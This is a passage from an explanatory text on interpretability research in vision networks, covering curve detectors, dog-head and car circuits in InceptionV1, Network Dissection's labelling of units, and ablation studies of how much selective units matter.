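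The ten units also have similar circuits. From one unit to another, the pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation, a property the team calls equivariance. Someone who understands one unit's circuit therefore understands most of the other nine. This makes around 50,000 weights manageable, but it also makes curves an unusually favourable case, because a dog-head detector has no such set of rotated copies for researchers to learn from.

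To test this understanding, the team built a curve-detecting network by hand. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) calls it a clean-room reimplementation, meaning that the researchers worked from their account of the algorithm instead of copying the learned weights. A small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers. The researchers then showed drawn curves to both the hand-built network and the original. *Curve Circuits* reports that the hand-built units approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations.

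This is stronger evidence than a plausible reading of the weights, since a wrong account of the algorithm would probably not have produced working curve detectors. It shows that the algorithm is sufficient for drawn curves, but the algorithm may leave out some of what the trained network does. The handmade units worked less well with varied colours and textures, and some of the smaller, unexplained weights may matter for those.

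### Curves that no single unit detects

The ten units seemed to form a nearly complete family, with gaps at some orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) looked for detectors at the missing orientations using sparse autoencoders, which search for directions across many units. Gorton applied the method to the branch of mixed3b where the curve units are concentrated, then repeated the tests with drawn curves on the resulting features.

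Some features closely matched the known curve units. Others responded to curves in several of the orientations that no unit covered. So the layer's activations contained information about these orientations, but a researcher examining one unit at a time would not have found a detector for them.

Gorton also examined one of the double curve detectors, which the original team had suspected of having two meanings. The autoencoder mostly split it into three features, one for each curve and a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity, which pushes them to use fewer features at once. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation fell for the double-curve feature and rose for the two single-curve features.

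The trend suggests that the unit carries two separate curve features. It also means that the features found this way, and therefore their number, depend partly on a setting the researcher chooses as well as on InceptionV1. Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents examples rather than a systematic count. Even so, it weakens the idea that each curve feature has its own unit, which curve detectors had seemed to illustrate best.

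### Curve features in other networks

Olah and colleagues found units similar to InceptionV1's curve detectors in three other convolutional networks, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, which makes it less likely that the detectors are an accident of InceptionV1's design. Some early features also appeared in networks trained to recognise places instead of the objects in ImageNet. Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal because they had not compared the units and circuits systematically.

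Vision transformers are a harder test because their design is different. They cut an image into square patches and process the patches much as a language model processes tokens. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to extract features from every layer of three such models, and people examined about 6,600 of these features by hand. In the second layer of one model, trained to classify images, several features responded to curves, each at a particular angle, and together they covered all angles.

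The study also traced how the model computes a feature for the upper half of a curve. Features for colour contrast in the first layer contributed to a line detector in the second. Line detectors contributed to a curve detector in the third, and line and curve detectors together contributed to the more complex curve feature in the fourth. Olah's team had found a similar progression in InceptionV1. However, the transformer study estimated the strength of each connection with a gradient-based approximation instead of reading it from a grid of weights, so the two results match in the order of the steps but not in the details.

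The match is also between features, not single units. The transformer's features are directions in the residual stream, where, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out, there is no particular reason for a single coordinate to mean anything. In a blind comparison, the researchers and 16 non-experts both rated the features as more interpretable than the raw neurons in every layer. The recurrence of curve detectors is therefore good evidence that networks tend to represent curves and build them from lines, but much weaker evidence that they tend to give each kind of curve its own unit.

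### Ten detectors or one continuous region

Gorton's result suggested that InceptionV1 has many curve features, some in single units and others spread across several. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that these are all partial views of a single manifold, a continuous region of activation space that InceptionV1 uses to represent curves. In their account, a curve's orientation determines where in the region its activations lie. Cammarata, who had labelled the images for the original study, is a co-author of the paper.

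A circle gives a simple model of this idea. Let a curve at angle θ correspond to the point (cos θ, sin θ). A unit that prefers the angle φ can read this point with the weights cos φ and sin φ and a bias of −0.8, which gives

a = ReLU(cos θ · cos φ + sin θ · sin φ − 0.8) = ReLU(cos(θ − φ) − 0.8)

This unit is active only if the curve lies within about 37 degrees of its preferred angle. Ten such units, spaced 36 degrees apart, cover the whole circle. A curve at 50 degrees activates the 36-degree unit at 0.17 and the 72-degree unit at 0.13, and the others output zero.

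Testing the units separately would reveal ten detectors, each with its own preferred angle, but all ten respond to the same point. Determining the angle takes both active units, because the unit for 36 degrees also outputs 0.17 for a curve at 22 degrees.

Fel and colleagues looked for such a region in InceptionV1 using a block-sparse featurizer, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that groups directions into blocks and switches each block on or off as a whole. They gave each block 16 dimensions and showed the network drawn curves in all orientations. A single block stayed active for every orientation and reconstructed the full range as one connected loop. Individual units and sparse autoencoder features each responded to only a narrow range of orientations.

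The loop is more complicated than a circle. Fel and colleagues described the block's output m(θ) as a sum of waves, or Fourier modes:

m(θ) = Σₖ (uₖ cos kθ + vₖ sin kθ)

Here uₖ and vₖ are fixed directions in activation space, and k is the number of times a wave repeats in one full turn of the curve. The first mode accounts for 59% of the variance and distinguishes all 360 degrees. The second accounts for 18% and gives the same value for a curve and its opposite, which may explain why some families of curve units respond alike to both. The third accounts for 12% and repeats every 120 degrees.

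The extra modes also allow narrower tuning. If a unit uses only the first mode, its response follows cos x, where x is the distance from its preferred angle, and falls to zero at 90 degrees. With the first three modes, the response can follow cos x + cos 2x + cos 3x, which falls to zero at 45 degrees.

Enough waves can describe any closed loop, so the higher modes could be an artefact of the method. To test this, Fel and colleagues kept only the first mode of the input to the block and replaced the rest with random noise of the same total strength. The second and third modes of the output then fell to 0.04% of the variance each, so it is very unlikely that noise or the block itself created the original ones.

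The test does not settle whether the region is a better description than ten separate detectors. Any set of units with smooth, overlapping responses traces a loop in activation space as the angle changes, so the original account already implied a loop. Fel and colleagues object to dividing the region up. They think the many separate features that a sparse autoencoder finds are a product of the method, which has to cover a curved region with straight directions. Goodfire, the company behind the study, similarly says elsewhere that no single feature of a sparse autoencoder captures a whole curved region, but that a group of them can be used to reconstruct it.

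Fel and colleagues' main quantitative argument for blocks comes from another network, DINOv3, whose activations they could describe in fewer bits with multidimensional blocks than with single directions. For InceptionV1, their evidence is that one block can hold the entire range of orientations. They describe this part of their work as purely statistical. They measured how the activations vary with a curve's angle, but did not move a point along the loop to test whether the later circle and spiral detectors respond as if the curve had turned.

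## From fur and whiskers to heads and cars: how later detectors are assembled

In InceptionV1, detectors for dog heads and cars come several layers after the curve detectors and use input from detectors for curves, textures and small parts. To trace this progression, Olah's team sorted the 1,056 units in the first five layers, about a tenth of the network, into families of similar units. It used visualizations, photographs and the weights into and out of each unit. The team spent months on some units and only a few minutes on many others, and it regards many of the families as groupings made for convenience.

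### The first five layers

Most units in the first layer are either Gabor filters, which respond to an edge or stripe at one angle, or colour-contrast units, which respond to one hue next to its opposite. A Gabor filter for a dark-to-light edge outputs zero when the edge runs from light to dark. Some units in the second layer add up filters for both cases, so they respond to the edge whichever side is darker. They are also less sensitive to the edge's exact position, like the "complex cells" neuroscientists have found in animals.

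In the third layer, about a quarter of the units respond to longer lines, and others respond to tiny curves and corners. The fourth layer, mixed3a, has units that respond to fuller curves, triangles and small circles, and a few that detect the absence of colour. Almost all the large weights into those few units are negative and come from units that respond to colours, so each one in effect computes "not (colour 1 or colour 2 or …)".

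The fifth layer, mixed3b, contains detectors for object boundaries, spirals and eyes, and crude detectors for very small heads. Its fur detectors respond to fur that parts in a particular direction, like the hair on a person's head. Their weights arrange simpler fur units from mixed3a so that the strands converge. But many mixed3b units are hard to describe. Some seem to be early versions of detectors for an animal's body part but still respond to many other things.

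The team sorted the units by eye, so it could have seen families that were not there. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020) tested this by predicting what a different network would learn. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half the units had to come in 16 rotated copies. It classified photographs very badly, but its version of mixed3b had curve, boundary and fur detectors like those in InceptionV1.

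### High-low frequency detectors, in networks and in mice

Neuroscientists had found cells for edges and curves in animals long before anyone found such units in InceptionV1, but high-low frequency detectors were more of a surprise. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes fifteen units in mixed3a that respond when one side of their receptive field contains a fine pattern and the other side a coarse one. A typical example is a hummingbird's head feathers in front of a blurred background. The units also respond to watermark text, so the change in texture they detect need not be the edge of an object.

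All fifteen draw on the same two groups of earlier units, one for fine textures and one for coarse textures. For a detector that prefers the fine texture on the left, the circuit amounts to

a = ReLU(F_left − F_right + C_right − C_left + b)

where F and C are the activity of the fine and coarse groups on each side, and b is the bias. The other detectors have the same arrangement at different angles. They mainly contribute to boundary detectors in the next layer, which combine changes in texture with edges and changes in colour, and mostly ignore which side is finer. Schubert and colleagues found similar units about a third of the way through three other networks.

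Olah and colleagues hoped that artificial networks might predict a feature that biologists would later find in brains. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors were a candidate. Six years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues reported mouse neurons that they say closely parallel these detectors (*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, 2026).

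They asked a more general question, how much an image can change without weakening a neuron's response. They showed awake mice 5,100 photographs, recorded thousands of neurons, and trained convolutional networks to predict the responses. They used these models to compute 20 images per neuron that differed from one another as much as possible but were all predicted to activate it strongly. They then showed the images to the same mice. Across 500 neurons, the average response was 75% of the response to the single best image, not far below the predicted 85%.

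For many neurons, one part of the receptive field required a fixed pattern, while the other responded to almost any piece of a certain texture. Images that combined a fixed pattern with a variable texture in this way drew 86% of the response to the original set, compared with 31% for images that varied the texture across the whole field. In about 77% of neurons, the part with the variable texture preferred finer patterns than the fixed part.

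Evidence from living neurons thus supports the two-part structure, but the evidence on fine and coarse patterns comes mostly from the models. The mouse neurons also resemble InceptionV1's detectors only in part. On one side, the network's detectors respond to coarse textures in general, whereas the mouse neurons respond best to one particular pattern.

### A whisker detector with the label "cat"

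A detector for part of an object can easily be mistaken for a detector for the whole object. For example, Network Dissection, an automatic method that names a unit after the concept its activity matches best, links unit 372 of mixed3b to cats. Olah's team examined the unit and concluded that it appears to detect whiskers pointing left. Both descriptions predict the same response to most photographs of cats, but a seal's whiskers or a cat seen from behind would distinguish them. Network Dissection also weakly matched several apparent curve and boundary detectors in this layer to objects that such an early layer probably can't detect.

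### An invented cat detector

A later unit could combine whiskers with other parts to detect cats. Suppose it has three inputs and computes

score = ReLU(1.0 · eyes + 0.8 · whiskers + 0.6 · fur − 1.5)

| Eyes | Whiskers | Fur | Total before ReLU | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

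With inputs of 0 or 1, this is a reasonable cat detector. No part is enough by itself, and the score is highest when all three are present. The unit outputs zero for both a pair of eyes and an empty wall, so its output doesn't distinguish them. Nor does the output show which parts were present. A face with all three parts at strength 1 scores 0.9, and so does fur alone at strength 4, or any other combination whose weighted inputs add up to 2.4.

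The score alone therefore does not show what caused it. The separate contributions would, since they are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 for the face but 0, 0 and 2.4 for the fur. The unit passes on only the result, so a later layer would have to get this information from other units.

How much this matters depends on which inputs occur in practice. Fur alone activates the unit only above a strength of 2.5. If no photograph produces such a strong fur signal, fur alone will never activate the unit. If close-ups of rugs do, the unit is partly a rug detector, and we can't tell this from its weights and its response to cats without also knowing the range of the fur input.

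### Dog heads facing left and right

The invented unit also ignores where the parts are, while the dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 takes their positions into account. ImageNet includes about a hundred kinds of dog, so the network has many units for dogs. Olah and colleagues traced one group of these units through four layers, from mixed3b to mixed4c.

For three layers, the circuit has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each pathway first detects fur in a particular orientation, then heads and heads with necks. A head-with-neck unit has positive weights for a head only on the side where the head should be. At each step, the units in one pathway inhibit those in the other. In the fourth layer, units excited by both pathways respond to a dog's head facing either way. Their weights extend from the centre in a different direction for each pathway,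 so the snout ends up in the same place.

A simplified version shows what the inhibition adds. Let L and R be the evidence for a head facing left and right:

head = ReLU(L − R) + ReLU(R − L)

If one of L and R is 1 and the other is 0, the result is 1. A jumble of eyes, fur and snouts that fits both directions equally well has L = R = 1, so the result is 0. Adding L and R would give the jumble a score of 2, twice that of a real head. The inhibition in InceptionV1 is less complete than this, but Olah and colleagues note that it makes the circuit behave somewhat like an "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

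Olah and colleagues were surprised that training produced such a circuit, because the network could have responded to the parts in any arrangement. Mirrored pairs are common in the middle layers. Besides the pair for dog snouts, the team found pairs for S-shaped curves and for a person beside an animal. A unit for a person on the left takes positive input from human detectors on the left and dog detectors on the right, and negative input from human detectors on the right and dog detectors on the left.

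*Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* reports that cells in one face-responsive region of the macaque brain respond alike to left and right profiles, as do units in the last layers of networks trained to recognise objects. This similarity doesn't show that the cells get their input from two competing pathways.

### Cars: windows above wheels

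The car detector in mixed4c is simpler. It receives positive input from window units in the upper part of its grid and from wheel units in the lower part. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a separate image of what the weights at each grid position jointly favour. The upper images show windows and the lower ones show wheels. Such an image can mislead if one position responds to several unrelated things.

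Wheels at the top and windows at the bottom inhibit the car detector. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, cite this as an example of selectivity that comes from inhibition as well as excitation. An upside-down car has all the right parts, but their positions should inhibit the detector. In the next layer, the car signal no longer has its own unit and spreads over units that mostly respond to dogs.

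### How strict the hierarchy is

The dog-head circuit roughly fits what the word "hierarchy" suggests, with each layer building its features from slightly simpler ones in the layer before. But Olah and colleagues mention that parts of a head also influence the last units more directly, without passing through the left and right pathways.

Later layers can also repeat features from earlier ones. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) found features in mixed4c so similar to those in mixed4b that they seemed to be copies. The paper also describes a circuit in which features for left-facing and right-facing animals feed a feature for animal faces, which in turn feeds features for fluffy white dog fur and dog legs. In this circuit, a detector of a whole face contributes to detectors of parts and textures.

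Something similar happens in the vision transformer of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* traces how it recognises a tennis ball. Features for the background and the ball's texture come first, followed by features for edges, a round object and a ball, and then one for the ball's characteristic stripes. The order is generally from simple to complex, but the stripes are a surface detail detected after the ball itself, and some of the early evidence comes from the background.

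Many networks also have shortcuts that add a layer's input directly to its output. *clip enrichment circuits*, a project on a version of CLIP with such shortcuts, estimates that one unit gets 99.66% of its activation from an earlier unit in this way, which makes the later unit little more than a copy. Another circuit combines a detector for the written name "Trump" with one for pictures of him. The project's members express doubts about how reliable their measure is, but either case shows that a unit's layer doesn't reliably indicate how much processing produced its activation.

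The effects of different routes through a network can also cancel out. Researchers often estimate how one unit influences another two layers later by multiplying the weights along each route between them and adding up the results. Voss and colleagues show that this fails for a boundary detector that responds to fine texture on either side. At a given position, fine texture has a positive effect through one high-low frequency detector and a negative effect through that detector's mirror image, so the sum is about zero. The fine-texture units then appear to have no influence on the boundary detector, although they affect it strongly through both routes.

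Liu and colleagues measured such cancellation in a small network trained on handwritten digits. One early unit was strongly active on images of a 3 but had little net effect on the network's score for "3". They calculated the contribution of each of the 16,384 paths from this unit to that score and found that many had substantial effects, but the positive and negative ones nearly balanced. A unit with little net effect can therefore still have strong effects along individual paths, which makes the result of removing it harder to interpret.

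A more direct check on a circuit is to edit its weights and see whether the network changes as predicted. Olah and colleagues presented this as a way to prove an account of a circuit wrong, and planned to try it on the dog-head circuit in a later article. The online journal Distill, which published the series, lists nine articles in it, none devoted to that circuit. The team gave the curve circuit a much stronger test by rebuilding it with weights set by hand. For dog heads and cars, the published evidence comes mainly from reading the largest weights, and Voss and colleagues say they do not know how much the many small weights matter.

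Some networks depend on a large share of their connections. *FlyHack* (2026) examines ten models of the fly's visual system that detect the direction of moving stripes. The researchers measured the effect of each of 604 connections on its own, then kept the most important ones and switched off the rest. It took a median of 320 connections to reproduce most of a model's behaviour. When they instead replaced the other connections' signals with their averages for the same stimulus, a handful of connections often seemed to be enough. But most of these small sets contained no path from the model's light-sensitive cells to its output, and the averages were supplying information about the stimulus.

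Reading weights by hand is also too slow for large models, as *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) points out. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Žukowska et al., 2026) introduces an automatic test of connections in vision transformers. The test removes an object from a photograph, fills in the gap, and runs the network on the altered picture while restoring the signals from the original photograph along a chosen set of connections. If the network responds as it did to the original, those connections carry the information it needs to recognise the object.

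## Counting concept units across a network, and removing them

Researchers chose the curve, dog-head and car detectors and studied them by hand, so these units do not show how common such detectors are. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that automatically labels every unit in a network by comparing where in an image the unit is most active with where a concept appears. This comparison measures coactivation. To test functional role, researchers later removed units and measured what the networks could no longer do.

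### How Network Dissection labels a unit

The method needs images with the concepts already marked. Bau and colleagues combined five labelled collections into one, Broden, which covers 1,197 colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Texture and scene labels apply to whole images, and the other labels apply to individual pixels. A pixel on a black cat's leg, for example, has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black".

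For each unit, the method then takes four steps:

1. It runs all the images through the network and records the unit's activation at every position.
2. It finds the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of these positions.
3. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the image and marks the region above the threshold.
4. It measures how far the marked regions overlap with the regions that carry each concept's label.

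The measure of overlap is intersection over union, or IoU. If M is the unit's region and L the concept's, then

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one of them, with each count summed over the images before dividing. The unit gets the label of the concept with the highest IoU, and it counts as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

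Suppose a unit's region covers 1,000 pixels, a concept covers 4,000, and 200 pixels belong to both. The union is 1,000 + 4,000 − 200 = 4,800 pixels, so the IoU is 200 / 4,800, or about 0.042, and the unit passes. Yet 80% of its region lies outside the concept, and it misses 95% of the concept's pixels.

Even if the unit's region lay entirely inside the concept, the IoU would be only 1,000 / 4,000, or 0.25. A low score can therefore mean that the unit often responds to something else, or just that its region is much smaller than the concept. The threshold fixes the size of the region in advance, so no unit can score high on a concept that covers a large part of the images.

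Freiesleben finds the scores unimpressive. Even the best examples in the 2017 paper reach an IoU of only about 0.3, and the paper does not explain its cut-off of 0.04. In ResNet, the network with the most detectors, a small fraction of units pass that cut-off, and they match only about a quarter of the concepts.

The arithmetic weakens this objection, since 0.3 may be close to the maximum for a common concept, and 0.04 is far above chance. If the 1,000 pixels in the example are the top 0.5% of 200,000, the concept covers 2% of all pixels, and a random region of the same size would share about 20 pixels with it, for an IoU of 0.004. But a unit that only just passes may respond mostly to other things, so calling it a detector of the concept is generous. The 2017 paper notes that networks keep the same ranking whatever the cut-off, which supports comparisons between networks but not the label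 of any particular unit.

They also asked online raters to check the labels. For each unit, raters saw 15 images with the unit's most active regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of those regions. The test used a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places, and included only units for which people had already found a valid description. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of those written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%.

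Some of the errors occur because the method can only choose among Broden's concepts. It gave the label "chequered" to a unit that people had described as a window detector, and "crosswalk" to one where people saw horizontal lines. The whisker unit labelled "cat" is a similar case.

### Counts by layer and by task

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, sorted the AlexNet units with valid descriptions by type:

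| Layer | Units | With a valid description | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

Colours and textures account for nearly all the described units in the first layer, while objects account for more than half in the fifth. The object units in early layers are less certain. A new group of raters accepted only 68% of the human-written object descriptions in the second layer, compared with 90% in the fifth.

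Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, made a similar count for VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, also trained to recognise places. This time a segmentation model marked the concepts, and the threshold kept the top 1% of activations. Units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 different objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, units matched 28 objects and 25 parts, the most parts of any layer. The number of parts peaks in an earlier layer than the number of objects, as one would expect if the network builds objects from parts, although a count can't show which units feed into which others.

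The counts also depend on the task a network is trained on. A network that learns to add colour to grey photographs has almost no colour units, presumably because its input contains no colour. Networks trained to recognise places have more object detectors than networks trained on ImageNet's objects, perhaps because most places contain several objects that help identify them.

Further training can change which concept a unit responds to. Zhou, Bau and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued training it on images of places. A unit that had responded to white dogs became a waterfall detector, and two other dog units came to respond to horses and cows. About 54% of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer kept their concept. When a unit's concept changed, the old and new concepts often had similar colours or textures.

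### Units compared with random directions

A match between a unit and a concept would mean little if random combinations of units matched concepts equally well. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), using AlexNet and a network that reads handwritten digits. They compared the images that most strongly activated a single unit with those that had the highest values along a random direction in the same layer. In both networks, the images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a unit. The team concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units.

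Network Dissection made it possible to replace this visual impression with a count. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each of the 256 new coordinates was a mixture of all the old units. A case with two units shows what this does. Let a respond to trees and b to beds, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

u = (a + b) / √2 and v = (a − b) / √2

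Both trees and beds now raise u, so u stands for neither. But no information is lost, because a still equals (u + v) / √2.

The rotation reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. If concepts were equally easy to find in every direction, the rotation would have changed which concepts the coordinates matched but not how many.

The rotation does not make the layer less useful for classification. If f(x) is the layer's output, g the rest of the network and Q the rotation, then

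g(f(x)) = g(Qᵀ(Q f(x)))

A network that first undoes the rotation produces exactly the same outputs as before. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained the later layers from scratch, accuracy was 51.7% with rotated activations and 51.9% with the original ones. They also repeated the rotation ten times on each of two networks and confirmed that it reduces the number of detectors.

They also found a likely reason why Szegedy and colleagues had seen no difference. The top images for one rotated direction consistently showed heads, as they would for a good head unit, but over the whole collection the direction had a lower IoU than the best single head unit. The images that activate a direction most strongly can look alike even if the direction is a poor detector at lower activations.

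The test is good evidence that training tends to align concepts with units. But it compares units only with random directions, and a well-chosen direction might match a concept better than any unit does, as with the curve orientations that Gorton found outside single units. The alignment also isn't necessary for good performance. Bau and colleagues trained an AlexNet with batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations during training. This network had far fewer detectors than the standard version but was slightly more accurate, at 50.5% against 50.0%.

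### Are selective units important?

Even a unit that matches a concept closely may have little effect on the network's answers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by setting units to zero one at a time. Instead of a unit's match with a concept, they measured its class selectivity, which is how strongly it prefers one of the classes that the network has to tell apart:

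selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 3 for bedrooms and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. A unit that is active for only one class has the maximum selectivity, 1.

In three image networks, removing more selective units did little or no more damage than removing less selective ones, which suggests that these networks did not rely mostly on selective units. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from early layers,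 and later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others.

Morcos and colleagues also found that relying heavily on single units is a sign of poor learning. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks with the same design and training images, the five that did best on new images lost less accuracy when units were removed than the five that did worst. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or finding the images that most strongly activate single units, may be misleading.

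Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. They removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50%. Such losses barely change overall accuracy because a drop of 23 points in one of 365 equally common classes lowers it by only 0.06 points.

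For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone cut accuracy by over 10% on at least one class. With 365 classes, the largest drop is bound to look big even if removing a unit only causes random errors, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions from the layer for comparison. The largest drops were smaller than those from removing units, which suggests that individual units do specialise.

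Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity does not predict how much removing it lowers overall accuracy. However, removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger maximum drop in accuracy on any one class. They also trained a simple classifier on units from three networks to predict which of the 365 classes each unit's removal would harm most, using only the unit's IoU with each concept. The classifier was right for 39% of units from two other networks. Coactivation with concepts is thus a useful guide to a unit's functional role, although it gave the wrong class for most units.

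The two studies have consistent results on overall accuracy but define "important" differently. Damage to particular classes is the better measure of whether units stand for concepts, because it shows whether removing a unit has a specific effect.

Class selectivity is also a poor measure of how well a unit matches a concept. Suppose a unit detects curves perfectly, and curves appear in half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If the unit's average activation is 1 for those classes and 0 for the rest, its selectivity is only about 0.33. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features, so their results may not apply to units like this.

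### Removing several units from a scene classifier

To allow for units that carry the same information, Bau and colleagues removed whole groups from VGG-16's last convolutional layer in their 2020 study. They ranked the layer's 512 units by how much the removal of each one reduced the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other places, using the training images. They then removed groups of units and tested the network on new images:

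| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four units most important for recognising ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them eliminated more than half of the network's advantage over chance on this class, and removing the 20 most important units eliminated nearly all of it. Without the other 492 units, the network recognised ski resorts almost as well as before but could recognise hardly any other place. On average across all 365 classes, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

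The damage is severe and specific, as Freiesleben's functional role condition requires. But Bau and colleagues chose the units for the damage their removal causes, not for their labels, so the experiment mainly shows that each class depends on a small group of units. The evidence that these units work as concept detectors is less direct. The four most important units for the ski resort class have plausible labels for a ski resort, and units that rank in the top four for many classes tend to have a higher IoU with a concept.

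Bau and colleagues found further evidence in adversarial examples. They altered a photograph of a ski resort imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a bedroom. Units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and units for beds, heads and sofas became more active in parts of the image that contained no such things. Over 1,000 altered images, activations changed most in the units most important to the original and the false class.

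Unit 150 of VGG-16 also shows that a network can learn a concept for which it never received a label. The unit responds to airplanes, although "airplane" was not among the network's training labels. The labels did include "airfield", "hangar" and "runway", but photographs of these places do not always contain an airplane. The unit's IoU is only 0.09, but a threshold on its activation separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6% (guessing would give 50%), even though the network was not trained on ImageNet. This is strong evidence that a unit with a low IoU can still be a good detector.

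Freiesleben makes two further objections to labelled units. One is that a concept often has many units, up to 37 for "airplane" in ResNet. The other is that removing units has too little effect. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, it lowered class accuracy by about 8% on average. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably reduce ResNet's ability to detect airplanes only slightly.

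The objection about numbers counts against the idea that each concept has a single unit, but the network could still have a redundant local code, or separate units for different kinds or views of airplanes. The inference about removing all 37 units is doubtful. Even in the 2018 study, removing a class's ten most important units one after another lowered its accuracy by more than 40% on average, while removing random units made almost no difference. The 2020 results on groups of 20 units also cast doubt on the inference, but neither study removed every unit with a given label.

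### Trees and doors in an image generator

Experiments on image generators come closer to removing a concept by its label. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, learns without labels to turn a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. A tree unit in a GAN may help to draw a tree, but it cannot be detecting one, because it is active before the picture exists.

Bau and colleagues studied a GAN trained on photographs of churches. They ranked the units in one layer by their IoU with the trees in the generated pictures and set the top 20 to zero. Across 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had been hiding them.

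They also set the 20 units that best matched doors to high activations at chosen positions. A door usually appeared if the position was on a building, with a size and style that suited the location, but almost never if it was in the sky or on a tree. The later layers must therefore combine the signal from the door units with information about the surroundings.

The units were labeled before the intervention, and the labels predicted its effect, so the experiment tests both of Freiesleben's conditions for the same units. But nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must also help to draw trees. Similarly, a GAN trained on kitchens drew large windows in many pictures even though the unit that best matched windows was inactive. The evidence favors a group of units for each concept over a single unit.

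### Can a network do without selective units?

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) criticises much of the research on single neurons for relying on appealing pictures and labels, but cites an earlier version of the GAN experiments as a good example of a causal test. It recommends stating in advance what a removal should do. For example, if a network relies on single units for curves, removing a curve unit should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to the unit's selectivity. If it relies more on combinations of units, removing a direction that represents curves should do more damage than removing any one unit.

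The bed and waterfall units roughly fit the prediction for single units. Zhou and colleagues did not test the alternative, because they removed random directions rather than ones chosen to represent beds or waterfalls.

Removal has another limit, which the same two researchers set out in *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020). It shows how a finished network copes without a unit that it has learned to use, but not whether the network had to learn such a unit in the first place. To find out, they added the average class selectivity of the units to the training objective:

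loss = classification error − α · (average selectivity)

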